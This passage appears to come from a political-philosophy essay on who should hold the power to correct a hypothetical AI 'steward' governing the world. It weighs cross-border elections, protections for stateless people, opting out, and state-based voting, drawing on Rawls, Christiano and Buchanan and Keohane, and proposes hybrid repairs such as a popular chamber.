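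The United States is preparing to make its partners choose sides on AI. China Economic Review's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (2026) summarizes a Reuters report on a draft letter to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI. Under the draft, any that also joined China's framework would be excluded from Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI supply chains. Kazakhstan has joined both. In *US AI take-sides push risks tech split*, Qi and Yin (2026) of the Chinese state newspaper Global Times quote the draft's warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Reuters could not establish when the United States would send the letter or whether officials might still change it. If a draft letter about supply chains can put pressure on Kazakhstan to choose, a vote on the steward would bring far more.

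### Delegates chosen across borders

People could elect delegates directly instead of relying on their governments. Voters in the delta could choose one delegate to speak for them on water, even if the delta spanned two countries. The delegates would hold the sixth key together, and voters could replace them at the next election.

Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgement and should not simply obey their opinions. Delegates would need some of this freedom, because they would hear evidence about the steward that their voters had not heard. Bristol's merchants disliked how Burke used his judgement, particularly on trade with Ireland, and in 1780 he withdrew from the election because he expected to lose. Voters could more safely let a delegate use her own judgement if they could remove her in this way. But a patron soon returned Burke to Parliament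 by giving him a seat at Malton, so removal works only if no one powerful can reappoint the delegate.

There is little experience with electing an international assembly other than country by country. Even the European Parliament, which voters have elected directly since 1979, fills its seats that way. Some governments would refuse to allow a free vote. The assembly could leave their countries' seats empty until people could vote safely, which would be better than letting those governments choose delegates and call them elected.

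An elected assembly can do only so much for small groups, because they elect few delegates. If five billion people elected 600 delegates in proportion to votes, each seat would represent about 8.3 million voters. The delta's 20 million people, many of them children, would elect one or two delegates, and the plain would elect two or three. The delta would at least have a spokesman of its own choosing to bargain with other groups, but it would still lose to the plain if only their delegates' votes decided the outcome.

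### People whom no state represents well

Participation by governments works worst for people who have no government willing to speak for them. A stateless person is someone whom no country's law recognizes as a citizen. The UN's refugee agency counts more than four million and believes the true number is much higher. Many Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people from Myanmar, are stateless because Myanmar denies them citizenship, and about a million of them live in Bangladesh as refugees. If a correction changed how the steward distributed food aid, Myanmar's government might not want these refugees to receive any, and Bangladesh's government would consider its own citizens first.

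Refugees with a nationality have a similar problem, since the government that would represent them is the one they fled. Members of an excluded minority may live in their own country and hold its passport, yet have no influence on what their government says on their behalf.

Governments also give poor evidence about such people. A United Nations summary describes a petition from the British Cameroons about immigrants from the neighbouring French territory. The Trusteeship Council had earlier taken no action because the administering power's representative assured it that the immigrants had the same privileges as local people. The petitioners replied that the immigrants could not vote, had too few seats on local councils and courts, and faced discrimination over public jobs and scholarships. Without a direct petition, the Council would have had only the representative's assurance.

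Cross-border elections would give these people an equal vote if the electoral register listed persons instead of citizens. But all the stateless people whom the refugee agency counts would be too few to fill a single seat, even if they were all adults and voted for the same candidate. They therefore need rights that don't depend on winning votes, above all a right to petition without a passport or a government's permission, and a guaranteed minimum of whatever the steward controls, such as food and water. They would also need help using those rights, which lawyers and advocates could provide if the people they represented could choose and dismiss them, as Samoans chose Nelson.

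### Leaving instead of voting

A critic might say that these arrangements are unnecessary if people can leave. Nobody needs a vote in a club she can resign from, and a country that could opt out of the steward's rule would have little reason to complain about who held the keys.

There is some historical support for this. Western Samoa became independent in 1962, and its people did not need a vote in New Zealand's elections after that. By then only three trust territories were left, according to a United Nations survey. Independence ended the subjection of people in the former trust territories much more completely than petitions had.

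However, people can leave only on the terms they are offered. In 1961 the UN held a plebiscite in the British Cameroons in which voters could choose to join Nigeria or the new Republic of Cameroon, but not to become a separate country. Keyholders who wrote the rules for leaving the steward could restrict the options in the same way, such as by letting a country leave the steward's courts only if it also gave up the power grid.

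The right to leave also protects a country's people only as well as the country could manage without the steward. Suppose the steward's services are worth 10 units a year to Indonesia and managing without them would be worth 4. The keyholders could order the steward to cut Indonesia's services to 5 units, and Indonesia would still be better off staying. If its own engineers then retired and its old power stations closed, managing without the steward might be worth only 1 unit, and the keyholders could cut the services to 2. A country that wanted a credible right to leave would have to keep spare hospitals, power stations and skilled people, which is expensive when the steward does the work better.

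Opting out doesn't stop effects that cross borders, so Indonesians who had opted out would keep their claim under the all-affected principle. It can also harm other countries. A country that left the steward's disease control might let an epidemic start, so the countries that stayed would have a reasonable objection. An opt-out could replace a vote if the steward provides a separable service, such as translation or a payment system with good alternatives, but not if it manages the air, the oceans or infectious disease.

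It also matters who decides whether to leave. If governments decide, the herders might lose a steward whose courts had protected them from their own government, or have to stay under one they hated. If individuals decide, each of them needs somewhere to live where the steward's rule does not reach, and stateless people have no territory to withdraw. The American colonies left Parliament's rule after an eight-year war, without consulting the about half a million people enslaved there.

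## Whether voting by states can be legitimate

Governments make most international rules by voting or signing treaties on their people's behalf, so an obvious alternative to the five keys is state-based voting, in which governments vote rather than individuals. In its simplest form, each of the UN's 193 members would have one vote on every correction, and a correction would need 97 votes to pass. Indonesia's government would have as much say as France's. So would Tuvalu's, which represents fewer than 10,000 people, and any government that had never held a free election.

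### Why let states vote?

One argument for voting by states is consent. A treaty normally binds a state only if the state has agreed to it, so a small country can keep out of schemes that larger ones design for their own benefit. A second argument is self-determination, the right of a people to choose its own political status and run its own affairs. Samoans would be about one voter in 38,000 in a worldwide vote of individuals, but as a state Samoa can at least bargain and refuse.

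Rawls worked out a philosophical version of the second argument in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He imagined representatives choosing principles for relations between peoples without knowing how large or powerful their own people was. He thought they would agree that peoples are free, independent and equal, and that each must keep its treaties and honour human rights. He also followed Kant in expecting a world government to become either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife.

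But Rawls's argument does not support a vote for every state. He wrote of "peoples" rather than states because he rejected the rights states have traditionally claimed to fight wars for their own interests and to treat their subjects as they please. His peoples are either liberal or "decent", and a decent people may lack free elections but must consult its main groups and answer dissent. He also didn't think equal peoples need equal shares in everything, since he expected larger peoples to contribute more to joint organisations and get proportionately more back.

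Christiano's defence of states relies more on accountability. In *Symposium on Thomas Christiano's Views on the Legitimacy of the International Order*, Martí describes Christiano's view as mainly statist but heavily qualified.

1. Nearly all states accept a few morally mandatory aims, such as peace, relieving severe poverty and avoiding environmental disaster, and they can achieve them only by cooperating.
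2. Reasonable people disagree about how to pursue these aims.
3. States are still the most effective institutions for making power answer to persons, and democratic states can carry their citizens' views into negotiations.
4. So the world should pursue these aims through agreements that states negotiate fairly and may refuse for good reasons.

Christiano lets a state refuse an agreement in good faith if reasonable people could share its doubts, for example about whether a scheme would really reduce poverty. It must then propose a workable alternative. Rejecting what 97 per cent of well-informed scientists believe is not an acceptable ground for refusal, nor is wanting others to carry the burden. A state that refuses on such grounds loses its immunity, and the others may press it, or perhaps even force it, to join. The right to refuse also lets rival associations of states try different solutions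 to the same problem.

The negotiations must be fair as well as voluntary. For Christiano, this means that states have equal bargaining power, or power "in proportion to population and major stakes". He admits that nobody can fully achieve this while bargaining power depends so much on wealth. For now he suggests open conferences, where rich states do not want to be seen bullying poor ones, and coalitions of poor states that work rather like trade unions. Christiano presents this association as the best feasible option, rather than making international institutions directly democratic (Álvarez 2016).

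### Governing together but not as one

Supporters of demoicracy accept that humanity is not a single people but think that separate peoples can still govern together democratically. The word comes from *demoi*, the plural of *demos*, and the political scientist Kalypso Nicolaïdis applied it to the European Union in 2003. She later defined it as "a Union of peoples who govern together but not as one". In her view, the EU should become neither a single state with a single people nor a mere alliance of governments.

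In a demoicracy, each people keeps its own elections and parliament, and the peoples share institutions for matters they can't settle alone. They also open their domestic politics to one another, so that a French citizen who lives in Germany, for example, can vote in German local elections. Citizens and parliaments can question another member's internal affairs without going through their governments, whereas a member of a federation has little right to question another's.

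If a demoicracy controlled the steward, parliaments and citizens' groups would therefore take part alongside the 193 governments, and a "people" would not have to be a state. The philosopher James Bohman, who sees demoicracy as a protection against domination, would let oppressed groups within a state count as peoples with a voice of their own. The herders could then object to the steward's schools without their government's permission. But someone would have to decide which groups qualify, which raises the boundary problem again.

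Critics reply that demoicracy only disguises the lack of popular control, since people without a common electorate may have no way to remove those who actually decide. But Francis Cheneval and Frank Schimmelfennig, who adapted Rawls's method to derive principles for a demoicracy, found that the EU was approaching those principles, though major deficits remained inside the member states. A worldwide arrangement would lack two of the EU's advantages. The EU admits only democracies, and a people can leave it, as Britain did in 2020.

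### The case against states as voters

The case against state-based voting depends on how well a government's vote can stand in for its people's.

1. People who live under the steward are entitled to roughly equal shares in correcting it.
2. Under one state, one vote, governments that speak for very different numbers of people have the same vote.
3. A government's vote gives its people a share only if they can choose and remove that government.
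4. Most people live under governments they cannot freely choose or remove.
5. Even an elected government may vote against the interests of its minorities, who have no other vote.
6. So state-based voting gives people very unequal shares in correcting the steward, and gives many people no share.

The second premise can be checked by arithmetic. The table shows the least populous groups of states that could decide a vote under several rules. It uses Worldometer's country population figures for 2026 and INED's world total, both based on UN estimates. The last column covers the case where each government consults its people and follows a bare majority, with every resident counted as a voter for simplicity.

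| Rule | Least populous group that can decide | People | Share of humanity | Share if only a bare majority in each state agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 193 states | 97 smallest states, from Hungary down to Tuvalu | 285 million | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| Two thirds of 193 states | 129 smallest | 727 million | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| Blocking a two-thirds vote | 65 smallest | 78 million | 0.9% | 0.5% |
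| Any three of five keys | Russia, the United Kingdom and France | 280 million | 3.4% | 1.7% |

At its worst, one state, one vote is almost exactly as unrepresentative as the five keys. Seven states (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) contain 51 per cent of humanity, and the other 186 could outvote them. The 97 least populous states would form a majority. If each of their governments relied on a parliament elected from equal districts, about 71 million people, or 0.9 per cent of humanity, could carry the vote by forming a bare majority in a bare majority of each state's districts.

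But the 97 smallest states have little in common and would rarely vote together. On average, 97 states picked at random would contain half of humanity, while three keyholders picked at random would contain about 15 per cent. One state, one vote is therefore much more representative than the five keys in a typical vote, even though its worst case is no better.

A defender could say that the relevant equality is between peoples, as Rawls's representatives would agree. The philosophers Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge objected that the representatives should stand for individual persons instead. Someone who didn't know which country she would live in would have a 3.4 per cent chance of living in one of the 97 smallest and a 51 per cent chance of living in one of the seven largest. She might want small countries to have some protection, but she would be very unlikely to let them decide how everyone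 else is governed.

It is less clear how many votes a large state should have. Votes in proportion to population would give India about 158,000 votes for each of Tuvalu's. In 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed using the square root of population instead. If citizens voted by tossing coins, the chance that one citizen's vote would break a tie in her country would fall roughly with the square root of the number of voters. Square-root weights would make up for this and give India about 400 votes for each of Tuvalu's. But citizens of one country often share an interest, such as keeping a river's water, and the more closely they agree, the stronger the case for votes in proportion to population.

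### Governments their people did not choose

The third and fourth premises concern authorisation. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, counts 74 per cent of humanity, or 6 billion people, as living in autocracies at the end of 2025, up from 50 per cent in 2005. It classifies India, China, Indonesia and Pakistan as autocracies. Indonesia's vote would therefore go to a government that, on this measure, Indonesians cannot freely replace.

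"Autocracy" covers a wide range of governments here. Nord and colleagues place 28 per cent of humanity in closed autocracies. Another 46 per cent live in autocracies that hold multiparty elections but fall short of the standard for democracy. Voters sometimes remove the government in such elections, as Zambia's did in 2021. India's government rejects its classification as an autocracy, but even if India were counted as a democracy, 56 per cent of humanity would still live in autocracies.

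These figures weaken Christiano's argument more than Rawls's, because Christiano defends states partly as the best existing means of making power accountable to people. Our World in Data reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016, when he published his replies to critics, to 2.2 billion in 2025. India accounts for most of the fall. States may still be the most accountable institutions available, but most people now live in states that are not very accountable to them.

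An unelected government still seems able to represent its people's interests in disputes between countries. It may fight as hard for its country's water as an elected one would, and in such disputes its people are probably better off with its vote than with none. But this argument fails when the interests of rulers and subjects diverge, for example over whether the steward should help governments find their critics. V-Dem counts 92 autocracies, only five fewer than the 97 votes needed to order such a correction, though V-Dem also counts a few territories without a UN seat.

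Voting by states can leave minorities unrepresented even when governments are elected. A government casts its country's whole vote, so if 60 per cent of its citizens favour a correction and 40 per cent oppose it, the international count leaves out the minority's opposition. If states have votes in proportion to population, the minority also adds weight to the vote against it. Similarly, the original US Constitution counted three fifths of enslaved people when allotting seats in the House of Representatives, which gave more power to the states that enslaved them.

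Álvarez adds that democratic governments favour their own citizens over foreigners and cannot easily do otherwise. Christiano accepts that rich democracies have broken their promises on aid, climate and trade for this reason, but he doubts that the bias is inevitable. He argues that citizens already care about distant fellow citizens, and that people protested against the Vietnam War partly out of concern for foreigners. This gives some hope, but a farmer in the delta should not have to rely on such concern when foreign governments vote on her river.

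### States under the two principles

Whether state-based voting satisfies the all-subjected principle depends on the type of steward. The treaty steward enforces rules that bind member states, so those states are subject to the rules and have a plausible claim to vote on them. A lawmaking steward directly binds every person, so a government could claim a vote only as its people's representative, and it would need their authority to act as one.

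The all-affected principle is harder to satisfy, because effects seldom follow borders. A correction that moves water from the plain to the delta may divide a country that contains both. If its government favours the plain, the people of the delta have the most to lose but no say in a vote by states. Equal votes for states could still be fair if whole countries had roughly equal stakes, and on some corrections they come fairly close. If the steward were deciding how far to let the sea rise, Tuvalu might cease to exist, and its people could fairly ask for far more than one vote each among 8.3 billion, though they have no such claim on most corrections.

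Lefkowitz (2016) argues in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* that if votes are equal but stakes are not, the resulting law is illegitimate by Christiano's own reasoning. Lefkowitz thinks the real advantage of an association of states over a worldwide democracy is that each state can decide whether to enter an agreement at all.

### Standards that ask for less than democracy

Perhaps democracy is too much to ask of any institution above the state. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, look for a middle ground between mere state consent and the democratic standards that people apply to states. By legitimacy Buchanan and Keohane mean an institution's right to rule, which is different from a widespread belief that it has that right. Their standard, which Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, summarises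 and criticises, has three main parts:

- **Consent:** democratic states must go on consenting to the institution.
- **Substance:** it must not violate basic human rights, do much less good than a feasible alternative would, or stray far from its own rules and purposes.
- **Knowledge:** people outside it must be able to find out what it does, criticise it and press it to revise its aims.

Giving each state one vote does not by itself meet the first condition. By V-Dem's count, if every democracy voted to dissolve the steward, they would have at most 87 of the 97 votes they needed. The steward would stay in power without their consent, and in this theory the consent of autocracies does not make up for that. The second condition is easier to meet, because a good steward might prevent far more hunger and disease than any alternative, though it would still have to respect the herders' rights.

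The condition about knowledge is harder to meet. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car, which is reason enough to suspect the car. States could order the steward to open its records to outside experts. That would help with facts the experts could check, but they might not understand the steward's reasons for a decision even if it hid nothing.

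Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) apply similar tests in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asking whether emerging arrangements are at least minimally democratic and fair in both their procedures and their outcomes. Testing procedures separately from outcomes matters for a steward, because good outcomes might distract people from a bad procedure. Tallberg and colleagues describe AI governance as a "regime complex", a web of partly overlapping bodies, none of them in charge, that issue guidelines more often than binding law. Governments can look for whichever forum suits them best. This favours governments with the staff to work in many forums at once, but also means that no single body can make the final decision.

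### When nobody can leave

These standards are undemanding partly because existing international bodies have limited power. Buchanan and Keohane argue that the idea of legitimacy philosophers apply to states is too strong for global institutions, which generally don't use coercion or claim as much authority as states do. They add that legitimacy does not "at present, at least" require everyone affected to take part in evaluating an institution's goals. A steward that made laws for the whole world would coerce everyone and claim everyone's obedience, so by their reasoning it should face a test at least as demanding as the one for states.

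Consent is also harder to obtain when no state can leave. Members of an ordinary organisation can tolerate unfair voting rules because a badly treated member can resign. No state can leave a steward that manages the climate or infectious disease for the whole planet, so a state that objects to a correction must either have a veto or be bound by the majority. If every state had a veto, and each of 193 governments independently had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing to a correction, all of them would agree only about 14 per cent of the time, so a harmful steward would usually stay as it was. If a majority can bind the states that voted no, those states have not consented, and it matters again that the majority might represent only 3.4 per cent of humanity.

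Periodic renewal might preserve some consent. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states could periodically reaffirm the treaties that create an institution, and a steward's mandate could likewise lapse every ten years unless states renewed it. This would be an effective check in the first decade. Later, a country that had closed its own hospitals and power stations would probably vote for renewal regardless of its opinion of the steward. Buchanan and Keohane cite a milder case, the trade negotiations of 1986 to 1994 that created the World Trade Organization. Poor countries agreed to the new rules, but their consent was nominal because the alternatives were so unattractive.

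Christiano's exceptions to the right of refusal could justify binding a few holdouts to a steward that nearly every state had freely accepted. If peace and a stable climate are mandatory aims, and a few holdouts would make the scheme fail, other states may force them to join. Christiano compares such holdouts to a group that insists on its own rules of the road, which would cause havoc even if its rules were better. But many states might refuse because they doubted that anyone could control a superintelligence, and they could propose ordinary treaties instead. Reasonable people disagree about whether such control is possible, so these states should keep their right to refuse. On Christiano's account, the community of states decides whether a refusal is reasonable, so the states that wanted the steward would be judging those that refused it.

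A single steward would also end the experiments that Christiano values. Two associations of states with different policies on poverty can compare results after ten years. With one steward for everyone, no country would remain outside for comparison, so it would be harder to tell whether an alternative would do much more good. Voting by states is therefore most defensible for a steward with several rivals or a narrow remit, and least defensible for one that governs everything everywhere.

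### Three repairs

Any of three changes would make a vote of states more legitimate.

| Repair | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Only democratically authorised governments vote | Every vote has an electorate behind it | Most of humanity goes unrepresented, and states of very different size still have equal votes |
| A popular chamber sits beside the states | Large populations count, and minorities can find allies abroad | There are more ways to block a correction, and some governments won't allow free elections |
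| Individuals can start a review that states must answer | People can complain without their government's help | Governments still make the decision |

Restricting the vote to democracies would keep out unelected governments, but on V-Dem's count it would leave at most 87 voting governments, which represent 26 per cent of humanity. The five states with keys contain 25 per cent. The democracies would therefore represent hardly more people than the five states do, although they would be different people, since China and Russia would drop out and dozens of smaller democracies would come in. The restriction would also punish people who have no vote at home by denying them representation in the global vote. Whoever judged which governments were democratic could exclude India's 1.48 billion people with one decision.

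The restriction works better as an added condition. A correction could require both a majority of all states and a majority of democracies. Autocracies could not then redirect the steward by themselves, but their governments would still have a vote.

A popular chamber would do more to make people equal. Each country would elect delegates in proportion to its population, and a lasting correction would need a majority in both chambers. The 97 smallest states could no longer change the steward's goals alone, and neither could the seven largest. Because delegates from one country could vote differently, the herders' delegate might join delegates from pastoral regions in other countries and oppose her own government.

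But each chamber could also block the other. Switzerland requires a majority of voters and a majority of cantons to amend its constitution. In November 2020, 50.7 per cent of Swiss voters supported a proposal to make companies liable for abuses abroad, but it failed because most cantons rejected it. If the steward were doing harm, governments representing 3.4 per cent of humanity could block a correction. One solution is to let either chamber pause the steward for a limited time but require both to approve lasting changes to its goals.

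The European Union has a version of the third repair. If a million EU citizens from at least seven member states sign an initiative, the European Commission must consider it and explain what it will or won't do. The first initiative to collect enough signatures, Right2Water, asked for a legal right to water. The Commission replied in 2014 without proposing the law the organisers wanted, but the campaign contributed to the EU's revised drinking water directive of 2020.

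The same proportion of the world's population would be about 18 million people. A country's majority could collect that many signatures fairly easily, but the world's known stateless people could not, even if all of them signed. Groups that a correction directly threatens would need a much lower threshold. States should also have to vote publicly on each complaint by a fixed date, since otherwise they could respond to every complaint without changing anything.

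The popular chamber does the most to correct for unequal populations, and the right of review does the most to help people whose governments ignore them. The two work well together, but neither makes up for the lack of free elections where people are afraid to vote or sign a petition.

### Starting with an unfair vote

None of this may be ready when a steward begins work. A vote of states would be much easier to arrange, since the governments, diplomats and meeting hall already exist. Goodin offers an argument for accepting such a start in *Global Democracy: In the Beginning* (2010). He points out that sceptics compare global democracy with mature national democracies, when they should compare it with how those democracies began. Early rulers had to answer to only a few people, and only for some of what they did. Over time, rulers had to answer to more people and for more things.

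British history fits this pattern. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to roughly one man in five in England and Wales, and women did not vote on equal terms with men until 1928. The 1832 electorate was undemocratic, but it was better than the one before it, and reformers used it to win a larger one. A vote of 193 governments could be a similar improvement on five keys.

The precedent has two weaknesses. First, franchises can also shrink. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered black voters in 1896 and fewer than 1,400 in 1904, after the state adopted a new constitution. More recently, democracy has been in decline since 2005. Second, even where the vote expanded, the people who already had it decided when. Two thirds of the Swiss men who voted in 1959 refused women a vote in federal elections, and women did not get one until 1971.

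The second weakness is more serious for a steward. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that ruling elites in the West extended the vote largely because they feared revolution. Rulers also needed people to work in their factories and fight in their wars. If a steward grew the food, ran the factories and kept order, governments would have less reason to fear people without a vote and less need for their cooperation. Without that pressure, a narrow franchise might last indefinitely.

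An imperfect start is easier to justify if the later stages don't depend on the goodwill of those who vote first. Before the steward began work, its founders could write into its rules that only states may correct it for the first ten years, and that every lasting correction after that also needs the approval of the popular chamber. Governments would have to be barred from cancelling that rule through a correction of their own. Only a worldwide vote of individuals could postpone the change, so any delay would be decided by the people waiting for a say.
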